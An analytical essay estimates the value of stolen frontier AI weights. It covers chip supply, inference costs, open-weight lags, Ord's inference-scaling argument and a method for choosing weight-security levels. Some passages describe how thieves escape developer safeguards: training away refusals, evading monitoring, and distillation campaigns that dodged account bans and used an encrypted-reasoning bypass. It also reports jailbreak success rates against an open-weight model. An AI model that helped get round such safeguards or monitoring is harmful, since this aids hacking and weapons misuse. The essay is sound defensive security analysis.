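American export controls limit which AI chips China can buy and have reduced its supply. Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China after tighter controls halted Nvidia's official exports, though Nvidia was preparing to sell a more advanced chip there. Huawei can't fill the gap alone, since Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

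Smuggling makes up part of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. ChinaTalk published an estimate of 2.7 million, which also counts Western chips that Chinese customers use through the cloud.

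The 80,000 chips in the largest example above would be only 3% to 4% of either total. That many chips could run tens of thousands of long attempts per day, or several runs on the scale of Navier–Stokes at once. They don't have to be in one place, because separate attempts at a task can run in separate buildings, as long as each building can hold a copy of the model. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. That is a serious handicap for training a huge model, but less of one for running separate attempts.

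These chips already have other uses. A second ChinaTalk analysis added up the computing needs of China's AI industry and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the estimated supply. Its author admits to a good deal of guesswork, but the match suggests that few chips sit idle. A large project with stolen weights would therefore delay other work, perhaps the training of a Chinese model. The government could reduce the delay by moving ordinary work to rented chips abroad and keeping the stolen weights on chips inside China. According to Epoch AI, American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, subject to restrictions on the users and purposes.

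Export controls would be a much greater obstacle if China wanted to give a stolen model to its whole economy. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about a million output tokens per day. Serving ten million people at that rate, with a model six times as expensive to run as Kimi and 25 input tokens for every output token, would take about 420,000 GB200 chips. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is around a million H100-equivalents, or between a third and a half of China's stock. A few top-priority projects would need far less, so controls on this scale probably can't prevent them.

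### Falling prices

A thief can keep stolen weights for years, and AI gets cheaper very quickly. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running a standard collection of benchmarks with the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and found that it fell by a median factor of 73 per year. Epoch AI's earlier estimate had a median of 50 and a range from 9 to 900, depending on the score. The rate is very uncertain. When Ruiloba Portilla gave more weight to the more precise trends, the estimate was a factor of 32,000 per year with one outlying score included and 27 without it.

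These estimates track the cost of reaching a given score with the cheapest model that can do it, and that model keeps changing. Much of the saving comes from newer models that are smaller or need fewer tokens to reach the same answer. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that an older rule for efficient training would recommend. A stolen model stays the same size and needs as many tokens as before, so the estimates don't imply that a $10 hacking run will cost 20 cents one year after the theft.

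The cost of running fixed weights falls only as chips, software and rents improve. SemiAnalysis' tests of DeepSeek R1 give a direct comparison because the weights are the same on both chips:

| Chip | Rent per chip-hour | Cost per million tokens at 50 tokens per second per user | Highest speed per chip (tokens per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H200 | $1.22 to $2.05 | $0.34 to $0.58 | 2,965 |
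| B300 (newer) | $2.26 to $3.00 | $0.35 to $0.47 | 15,868 |

At 50 tokens per second for each user, the newer chip saves little or nothing, because its higher rent offsets most of the gain in speed. At the highest measured speeds, it is about three times cheaper, though the two chips' maximums may come from different kinds of work. A patient thief would benefit most. Better software can add to these savings. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Most commercial services probably do this already, so a thief who adopts it would mostly be catching up with them.

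Chip rents could also rise. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold each year, while the capacity to supply them from a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold, so it expects large models to become more expensive to use. A thief who rents chips would pay the higher rents. One who owns them would not, although the other uses of those chips would become more valuable.

For a state or company that keeps a constant share of the world's chips, growth in capacity is the better guide to how much inference it can run. At Epoch AI's rate, it could get 3.4 times as many tokens from the same stolen weights each year as it did the year before. In a later Epoch AI index, which takes memory and the links between chips into account, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

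A thief could benefit more from the general fall in prices by training a smaller model to imitate the stolen one, though this would take more work and lose some capability. Otherwise, the thief's cost per token might fall by a factor of three in the year after the theft. By then, at Epoch AI's median rate of price decline, anyone could match the stolen model's original score for a fiftieth of the original price.

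## What stolen weights add to paid access and open-weight models

Instead of stealing weights, someone with a large inference budget could spend it on tokens from a developer or on chips to run an open-weight model. The value of the stolen weights depends on how much better the stolen model performs than the thief's best alternative.

Let S(B) be the stolen model's performance on the thief's task when the thief spends B on inference. Let A(B) be the best performance that any alternative gives for the same money. The marginal value of theft at that budget is

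V(B) = S(B) − A(B)

Both terms are capability curves, so V can grow, shrink or stay the same as the budget rises. The budget is in money rather than tokens because one model's tokens may cost several times as much as another's.

The theft costs C, which the thief could have spent on the alternative, so the full comparison is between S(B) and A(B + C). C would matter little to a large state, but it could make the alternative the better choice for a criminal group, since the same money could buy as many as 100,000 hacking runs.

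### Paying for the same model

A customer and a thief run the same weights, so with the same tokens and scaffold they should get about the same results. Theft adds value here by removing limits that come with the developer's service:

| Limit on customers | What changes for a thief |
| --- | --- |
| The model refuses some requests | The thief can train the refusals away |
| The developer monitors use | Nobody at the developer sees the work |
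| The developer can close accounts | The developer can't interrupt a long run |
| Rate and usage limits | Only the thief's own chips limit the speed |
| The price includes a profit | The thief pays only for computation |
| Some developers hide the full reasoning | The thief can read it and train other models on it |
| Some models are not for sale | The thief can use them at once |

Avoiding the seller's profit margin matters least. If half the price is profit, as Epoch AI guesses for GPT-5.5, a thief gets at most twice as many tokens for the same money. On the hacking curves, ten times the budget allows tasks about four times as long, so twice the budget allows tasks about one and a half times as long. A thief with few chips would lose much of that gain by running them inefficiently.

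Access to the full reasoning is more useful to a rival AI company. OpenAI shows its customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two copies of a model learned from a stronger one. The copy trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on hacking tests than the copy trained on summaries and final answers.

### How well the limits hold

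In 2026, developers and the American government said rivals were getting round these limits on a large scale to collect material for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's output. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

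OpenAI dealt with a later campaign faster. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw a little suspicious activity on 1 July, then 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July there were 15,000 suspicious users, and OpenAI shut the operation down. The users had copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation and asked the model to decrypt it in another. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence. According to 新智元, OpenAI now closes thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts in a week.

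We can estimate very roughly how much inference these customers got. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* covers a joint warning in which three American security agencies name six Chinese companies and describe billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. That suggests something like 1,000 tokens per exchange, so the 16 million exchanges with Claude would come to 16 billion tokens. This would cover 320 hacking attempts at 50 million tokens each, but it is only about an eighth of the output of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run.

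So account bans, rate limits and regional restrictions are weak against a well-organised customer. A thief with one valuable task may not even need to evade them for long: OpenAI took about four days from the surge in July to stop the campaign, and the Navier–Stokes run took 88 hours. (These are also only the campaigns that the developers caught.)

The campaigns are much weaker evidence about refusals and monitoring, because each distillation prompt looks harmless on its own. Anthropic's example asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, and only its repetition across hundreds of accounts is suspicious. A request for a working attack on a company's network, by contrast, is suspicious the first time. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple techniques for getting round such safeguards. These failed against Claude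 models with safeguards but worked 64% to 100% of the time against GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, and a determined attacker would go beyond simple techniques, so Claude's safeguards may be less solid than this suggests. Escaping those safeguards is probably still the main thing that a thief with a dangerous task would gain by stealing a model already on sale.

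Stolen weights add more when the model isn't on sale. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Nobody else could buy access, so a thief's best alternative was a weaker model. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that stealing an unreleased model has decent value if the model speeds up AI research. In its hypothetical example, a country that is behind in AI steals a model that makes its research five times as fast.

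### How far behind are open-weight models?

Paid access gives a thief the full capability of a released model but lets the developer block some uses, while open-weight models offer more freedom but less capability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks in AISI's tests, but complied after being asked a few more times. For a thief who wants to do something a developer would block, stolen weights therefore offer more capability than an open-weight model but hardly any more freedom.

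Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and looks for the date when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months on its own index.

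The lag is longer in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts it at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). On three new simulated networks, Kimi, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as a leading closed model from June, a lag of about five months.

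Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months where the questions were public but by 8 to 10 months where they were private. One possible reason is that public questions end up in training data.

All of these lags are also measured from the day a closed model became available. Raschka points out that the developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief inside the company could take one of those models, and its lead over open-weight models would be longer by the number of months the developer waited to release it.

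### Two curves and three answers

AISI's estimates of hacking time horizons show what happens to such a lead when the budget grows. They cover the best models at the time and one weaker model, which AISI describes only as a recent frontier model. Let the weaker model stand in for the thief's best alternative. At an 80% success rate, the horizons are:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Growth |
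| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best models (stolen) | 2 hours | 14 hours | 7 times |
| Weaker model (alternative) | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 6 times |
| Difference | 1.3 hours | 10 hours | 7.5 times |
| Ratio | 3 | 3.5 | 1.2 times |

Inference compute multiplies the value of theft more than sevenfold if that value is measured as the difference between the horizons, but barely changes it if measured as their ratio. The horizon estimates are too rough to distinguish a ratio of 3 from one of 3.5.

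The algebra behind this is simple. Suppose each horizon follows a power law, with the same exponent k for both models:

S(B) = sBᵏ and A(B) = aBᵏ

The ratio is then s/a at every budget, while the difference is (s − a)Bᵏ, which grows as fast as the horizons. The ratio stays constant and the difference grows for any two models that gain from inference in the same proportion. People may therefore agree on every measurement but disagree about whether inference multiplies the value of stolen weights, because some use the difference to measure that value and others use the ratio.

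A thief doesn't want hours of horizon, though. A thief wants a particular task done, and for that the useful question is which model can do it. If "can do" means at least an 80% chance of success, the same four horizons give:

| Length of the task | With 2.5 million tokens | With 50 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | Only the stolen model | Both models |
| 3 hours | Neither | Both models |
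| 10 hours | Neither | Only the stolen model |
| 20 hours | Neither | Neither |

A larger inference budget removes the advantage of theft for the one-hour task, because the alternative can now do it too, but creates an advantage for the ten-hour task. The value of theft therefore moves towards longer tasks. Whether the total rises depends on how many valuable tasks take 4 to 14 hours compared with 40 minutes to 2 hours. In hacking, the longer tasks probably matter more, since an attack on a whole company network takes an expert many hours.

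Extra inference didn't change closed models' lead in months over open-weight models in a comparison by AISI. On short hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. The matches were the same with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks.

But a month of lag makes a bigger difference at the larger budget, where horizons have doubled roughly every three months instead of every five. A lag of four and a half months means tasks 1.9 times as long at the smaller budget and 2.8 times as long at the larger. This suggests that a larger inference budget increases the ratio somewhat, though the comparison relies on two trends that AISI estimated from other models.

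### Spending more on an open-weight model

A thief with enough money could instead give the open-weight model a bigger budget. In the example, the weaker model's horizon grew sixfold when its budget grew twentyfold. If it kept growing at that rate, the model would need about eight times as many tokens to get from 4 hours to 14, or roughly 400 million per attempt. AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 costs $46 per 100 million tokens at list prices, so each attempt would cost about $185. Almost anyone who could steal a frontier model could afford many such attempts.

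Open-weight models are often cheaper per token as well, which matters because V compares the two models at equal cost. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Kimi's price as $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of what GPT-6 Astra cost. If half of Astra's price was profit and Kimi sells near cost, running a stolen copy of Astra would cost about 2.5 times as much per token as using Kimi. Spending the same money on Kimi would then buy 2.5 times as many tokens. On the weaker model's curve, that would lengthen the tasks Kimi can do by a factor of 1.7 and cut the stolen model's advantage from 3.5 to about 2.

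Both calculations assume that the weaker model's curve keeps rising. Sometimes it flattens, and then even eight or eighty times as many tokens doesn't help. AISI gave several models up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose runs cost only $1.19 each, didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was itself behind the leading models.

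How long such a plateau lasts depends on its cause. AISI can't tell whether the models lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task, a problem that a better scaffold might fix. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, whereas a rich thief would, and could retrain them too. So the stall at step 11 is good evidence that spending more on tokens alone won't always close the gap, but weaker evidence that money can't close it in other ways.

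For some tasks, the open-weight model is also already good enough. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a security fix before the fix reaches users. In experiments described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the published fixes and built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 of compute each. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. For a thief who wants to do this, stolen frontier weights would at best save some time and money. The weights would be worth more against software with no published fix, because the attacker would have the harder task of finding the flaw as well as exploiting it.

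The rich thief can also wait for a free model to catch up. By November, a few months after GLM-5.2 stalled, anyone could download a model that matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's three new networks, though neither model completed the hardest network that AISI set. At the current lags, someone who steals a model on the day of its release has about three to seven months before a free one matches it, and someone who steals it earlier has longer. That is plenty of time for an 88-hour run, even with a tenth of the chips, which would stretch the run to 37 days. Banerjee concludes from the short lag that frontier weights aren't worth much on the margin, even to a state that might pay $100 million for them. This is convincing for a buyer whose task can wait half a year, but much less so for an attacker who wants to get into a network before its defenders use the same new models to find and fix its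 security holes.

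## Does inference scaling make weights more or less worth stealing?

Toby Ord also thinks stolen weights are losing value, but for a different reason than Banerjee. If most of the cost of AI moves from training a model to running it, a thief who gets the weights for nothing still has to pay most of that cost. The opposite view is that a thief gains more by stealing a model that keeps improving with extra inference. Which view is right depends on what the thief wants to do with the model.

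### Ord's argument

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay from February 2025, Ord imagines that the training compute of leading models stays at about GPT-4's level while the inference compute for each task grows a hundredfold. The argument has five steps:

1. Training compute levels off, so new weights cost no more to produce than old ones.
2. New abilities come from using a hundred times as much inference per task.
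3. A thief has to pay for that inference, just as the developer does.
4. For anyone who uses the model on the scale of a leading AI service, inference costs far more than training did.
5. Free weights therefore save only a small part of the total.

The thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Ord noted that this cost was falling about fourfold a year as chips and training methods improved. At that rate, weights that cost $100 million to reproduce today would cost about $6 million in two years.

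In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord called the new situation "bring your own compute". The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, illustrated it with two extremes. If 99% of all AI compute goes into training, anyone who gets the weights gets almost everything free, but if only 1% does, the weights save them very little.

### Has training levelled off?

Training compute has grown more slowly than it used to. OpenAI had usually raised it about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. In mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still the one for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

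Anthropic has mostly stayed well below that. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company has disclosed that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training, and that many used "considerably less". A reply points out that the disclosure covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.

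These facts support Ord's first step, but the levelling off may not last. Epoch AI still puts the trend since 2020 at fivefold growth a year. It expects growth to return to that trend, at least for a while, because companies have kept building data centres and now have more computing power relative to the size of their training runs.

Weights can also improve without more training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text before post-training. This loss has kept falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A thief therefore gets the benefit of the developer's better methods and data, which chips alone can't provide, as well as its training compute.

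Ord no longer expects inference to take over completely. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he predicts that companies will divide their compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and inference, perhaps in the ratio 3:1:2, which would give inference a third of the total.

### Does inference dominate the cost?

On the hardest tasks, inference compute has grown by much more than the factor of 100 in Ord's second step. Ord's example was o3, an OpenAI model that could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. OpenAI has since spent millions of dollars on a single mathematical problem.

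It's harder to tell how much the average task has grown. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* attributes most recent progress to using more compute each time a model runs. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* adds that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. If so, further gains would have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which costs more to run.

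Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. Ord took it largely from a few points on an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its compute axis, and training methods have probably improved since. Some of the growth in inference also comes from models taking on larger tasks, as Greenblatt argued.

Nobody disputes the third step, that the thief has to pay for inference, though the inference for a hacking attempt can cost as little as $10.

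The fourth step doesn't match the accounts of at least one leading developer. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, with less than a third going to serving customers and most going to research and development. This split is far from Wiblin's 1% for training.

The final training run may be a small part of that research bill. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best. If training achieves 40% of that, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. The rest of the research budget pays for experiments, other models and learning how to do such a run well. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI also used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments.

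Ord counts only the saved training run, but an honest competitor would also have to repeat some of these experiments, though nobody knows how many. Epoch AI reasoned that companies catching up with the leaders should need fewer experiments for each training run. The accounts of the Chinese company MiniMax fitted this, but those of its rival Z.ai didn't. Much of a developer's research also goes into its next model, which a thief would have to steal separately.

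Free weights can therefore save a thief more than Ord's fifth step allows, even one who wants to serve many customers. But falling prices make theft less attractive for that purpose. In the same reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost.

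Epoch AI concludes that high inference costs are a temporary burden for the industry. These costs could last longer for a thief who keeps running the old weights.

### What changed in October

GovAI published a revised version of the essay as a technical report, Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), eight months after the first. The two versions treat theft differently:

| | February 2025 | October 2025 |
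| --- | --- | --- |
| Where training compute levels off | About GPT-4's level | About GPT-5's level |
| Value of securing weights | Falls | Falls "somewhat" |
| Thief with only a few tasks | Not mentioned in the discussion of theft | Some misuse risks may increase |

Ord uses the word "somewhat" in the summary and the heading, but still calls theft "much less appealing" in the discussion below it. The more important change is the exception, where Ord writes that a thief may not need to run the model on a large scale and may only want very good results on a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to get chemical or biological weapons. In that case, extra inference allows more models to reach the required level.

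The fourth step does not hold for this exception. Inference makes up most of a large service's costs because the service runs an enormous number of tasks. A thief with one task may be able to afford even a hundredfold increase in the cost of running it, and would get all the extra capability.

Ord's own rule of thumb from February shows how large the gain could be. It measures capability in orders of magnitude of training compute:

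effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra inference

On the chosen task, a hundredfold increase in inference would make the stolen model perform like one trained with 25 times as much compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). A 100,000-fold increase would match 3,200 times as much training compute if the model could use the extra inference, but Ord warns that many methods plateau long before that.

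Ord raised this idea in the February essay when discussing laws that regulate models by training compute. He worried that someone might use 100,000 times the normal inference on a few important tasks and so reach "a new tier of model", but he didn't connect this with theft in the essay. Most of the attackers that worry security planners, such as criminals and intelligence agencies, have a few targets rather than millions of customers, so the exception covers most of the cases that weight security is meant to prevent.

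Hacking is a better example than the one Ord chose, because extra inference probably helps less in biology.

If more models can reach the required level, some of them will be open-weight, and a thief who can use one of those has no need to steal weights.

### The forum post

The January 2025 forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* made a similar argument a month before Ord. It predicted that fewer groups could run a leading model at full strength, because o3 at its highest setting then cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles. A terrorist group might steal a model but lack the money or chips to get much out of it, which would reduce the danger that one reckless group among many acts alone.

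The author also pointed out that even if a country stole a model, another country with more chips and electricity could use the same model to outcompete it. However, inference scaling might let developers reach the same performance with smaller models, which would be easier to steal.

The argument about running a model at full strength matters less if a thief doesn't need to. A criminal group could afford hundreds of ordinary hacking attempts, though not a run with 10,000 agents. Large stocks of chips are also more widely spread than the argument might suggest. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

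Having more chips than the thief is an advantage in competing to serve customers or develop better AI. It helps less against an attack on one network, since the thief needs only enough chips to find one way in. It still helps somewhat, because the country with more chips can use them to find and fix flaws in its own software first.

### One rise in cost, two effects

A thief might use the weights to serve many users, attempt a few very hard tasks, or speed up its own AI research, and separating these uses makes the disagreement clearer. The same rise in inference cost can make weights less valuable for serving users and more valuable for a hard task, as an invented example shows.

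Suppose a company spends $500 million on training a model and then uses it for a billion routine tasks, so that training costs 50 cents per task. A thief avoids this cost but runs the model less efficiently and pays 20% more for inference. The thief could also use the model for one hard task that would be worth $10 million if it succeeded and that takes 10,000 times as much inference as a routine one. Inference then becomes a hundred times as expensive for both kinds of task because models now think for longer and give better results:

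| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference for a routine task, company | $0.10 | $10 |
| Total cost of a routine task, company | $0.60 | $10.50 |
| Total cost of a routine task, thief | $0.12 | $12 |
| Saving from theft on a billion routine tasks | $480 million | None |
| Inference for the hard task, at the company's cost | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of success with stolen weights | 1% | 30% |
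| Chance of success with the best alternative | 0% | 5% |
| Value of theft for the hard task | About $100,000 | About $2.5 million |

Before inference costs rise, the thief saves 50 cents per routine task on training and loses only 2 cents through inefficiency. Afterwards, inefficiency costs the thief $2 per task, so buying the service from the company at cost would be cheaper. The thief's advantage disappears once inference costs more than $2.50 per task. The thief could still offer the old, cheap answers, but customers could get better ones elsewhere.

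On the hard task, the thief's inefficiency adds $20,000 to the cost, which is small compared with a 25-percentage-point higher chance of getting something worth $10 million. But this result depends on the gap between the two success rates. If the alternative also had a 30% chance of success, the stolen weights would add no value.

### Which thieves want which use

Very few thieves are well placed to serve a stolen model to users. Banerjee argues that a country like Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI on price, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. If it offered a stolen model that wasn't yet on sale, the developer could release the model too and charge less than the thief. The developer could also identify the model as its own, for instance if it had trained the model to react to a secret phrase.

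The main exception is a large country whose companies can't buy the model, such as China. It might accept higher costs to give its own economy a better model. Ord's argument is strongest here, since such a service would take a large share of China's chips.

Criminals and intelligence agencies would naturally use stolen weights for a few hard tasks. Criminals would probably choose targets that need only a modest number of attempts, while an agency could run thousands of agents against one important network. Terrorists planning a biological attack would also use the weights this way, but they would gain less from extra inference and would still need laboratory skills.

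Rival AI companies, and governments that support them, have the most to gain from using a stolen model for research. They already have chips and engineers, and they can use the model to do research work itself or to produce training data for another model.

### Training data and research

A thief can make a large inference bill a one-time expense by running the stolen model at length on many problems, keeping the correct solutions and training another model to produce them directly. In a comment on the forum post, the writer Gwern argues that this is much of the point of reasoning models. When a long session finally reaches the right answer, the developer can remove the dead ends and train the next model on what remains, so that it learns to reach that answer with less searching.

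AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, shows how effective this can be. Ord describes how it played against itself, calling its network thousands of times to search for good moves. It then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days, its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s, so the final network could play at a professional level without search.

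In October 2025, Ord had not yet seen a company succeed with many such rounds on language models, and he thought the gains might soon run out. Most tasks also lack the definite winner that a game of Go has. But a thief can benefit from a single round. Epoch AI describes training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones as one cause of falling prices. It adds that these smaller models tend to be more brittle and do especially well on benchmarks, so one trained by a thief might be less useful than its scores would lead people to expect.

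In the example above, a million solutions from the stolen model would cost $10 million, at $10 each. If the new model then did similar tasks for 10 cents each, the thief would recover that sum after about a million tasks. Serving many users would become cheap again, which weakens Ord's argument even where it is strongest. But the developer can do the same with its own model, so the thief would be keeping up rather than gaining a lead.

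The scale is realistic for a company. A million solutions of 100,000 tokens each come to 100 billion tokens, less than OpenAI's agents wrote for the Navier–Stokes proof. A company with the weights wouldn't need false accounts to collect this material.

The stolen model's value as a researcher is much harder to estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly building their own successors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that AI-driven work used about 12% of the company's AI research compute during one week in July. As the other 88% shows, research takes a lot of compute besides what the AI researchers use, so a thief would need its own chips to train models and test the stolen model's ideas.

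The best outside study of the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has little basis for estimating how much faster a rival would work with stolen weights.

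### What remains in dispute

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said a thief with a great deal of compute might turn stolen weights into "something amazing". But he added that anyone with that much compute could have trained their own model, and called the matter "a little bit unclear".

The costs suggest this objection applies to only some thieves. At list prices, the output tokens for the Navier–Stokes run would cost $6.5 million, about a twentieth of the estimated $140 million cost of training with 10²⁶ operations. Many states and companies could pay for the inference but not the training. Even those that could pay for both might not know how to train an equally good model.

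Gwern and Ord also differ over how much inference can improve results. Gwern thinks search raises scores at once but soon stops working, after which only a smarter model helps. If so, the best weights stay valuable because no inference budget can make up for worse ones. Ord saw the same plateaus in 2025 but thought companies were quickly finding ways past them. If those methods also work on open-weight models, a rich attacker would have less reason to steal. If the methods depend on training that only the leading developers know how to do, the stolen weights would contain the results of that training, and a larger inference budget would make the weights more valuable.

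## Setting weight security with the thief's budget in the estimate

A developer has to protect its weights before that dispute is settled. It can roughly estimate how much protection they need, taking most of the numbers from RAND's attacker classes, published token prices, capability curves and tests of open-weight models.

### An estimate in six steps

1. Choose the attackers. List the RAND classes that might want the model, along with anyone they might sell it to.
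2. Give each attacker a budget for the task that worries the developer. It must cover running the model, which RAND's budgets for the theft itself do not. For an insider who plans to sell the weights, use the buyer's budget.
3. Find the stolen model's capability at that budget, from tests if they go that far and from a projection if they don't.
4. Find what the attacker could do for the same money with the best alternative.
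5. Repeat the comparison for later dates, because inference gets cheaper and alternatives improve.
6. Choose the lowest security level that stops every attacker for whom the theft would make a serious difference.

Theft makes a serious difference to attacker i if, at some time t years after the theft,

S(Bᵢgᵗ) ≥ Tᵢ > Aₜ(Bᵢ)

Here Bᵢ is the attacker's budget for the task. The thief's inference gets cheaper by a factor of g each year, so the same money buys gᵗ times as many tokens after t years. S is the stolen model's capability curve at today's prices, and Aₜ is the curve of the best alternative at time t. Tᵢ is the capability at which this attacker could do severe harm. The stolen model must reach that threshold and the alternative must fall short of it. Comparing both with a threshold avoids having to choose whether to measure the value of theft as a difference or a ratio.

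Even a test at the thief's full budget can underestimate S. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general methods, so their curves are a lower bound on what a skilled team could get from the same number of tokens. They also want tests at both small and large budgets, because the small ones show what attackers with little money could do.

Each RAND security level should stop the attacker class with the same number. If OC4 is the highest class for which theft makes a serious difference, the weights need SL4. A developer may still accept the risk of a lower level, as Google does when it recommends only level 2+ for models with dangerous hacking ability, but the estimate shows what that risk is.

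### A worked example

Most of the numbers in this example come from AISI's hacking time horizons. Suppose a developer tests a new model with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, while a criminal group would use 50 million and a state agency a billion. AISI has not estimated horizons at a billion tokens, so the last row assumes that the second twentyfold increase in budget brings the same growth in the horizon as the first. All costs assume the same price per token.

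| Who runs the model | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Stolen model's horizon | Best alternative's horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, in its test | 2.5 million | $0.50 | 2 hours | 40 minutes |
| Criminal group | 50 million | $10 | 14 hours | 4 hours |
| State agency (projected) | 1 billion | $200 | 98 hours | 24 hours |

The thresholds are invented. Say that a criminal group could do severe harm with a model that completes ten-hour hacking tasks. The state agency already employs good hackers, so only a model that completes forty-hour tasks would help it significantly.

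The model can do two-hour tasks in the developer's test, so the developer concludes that it is well below both thresholds. But the criminal group could do ten-hour tasks with the stolen model but not with the alternative, so the weights need at least SL3. The state agency could do forty-hour tasks only with the stolen model, which raises the required level to SL4.

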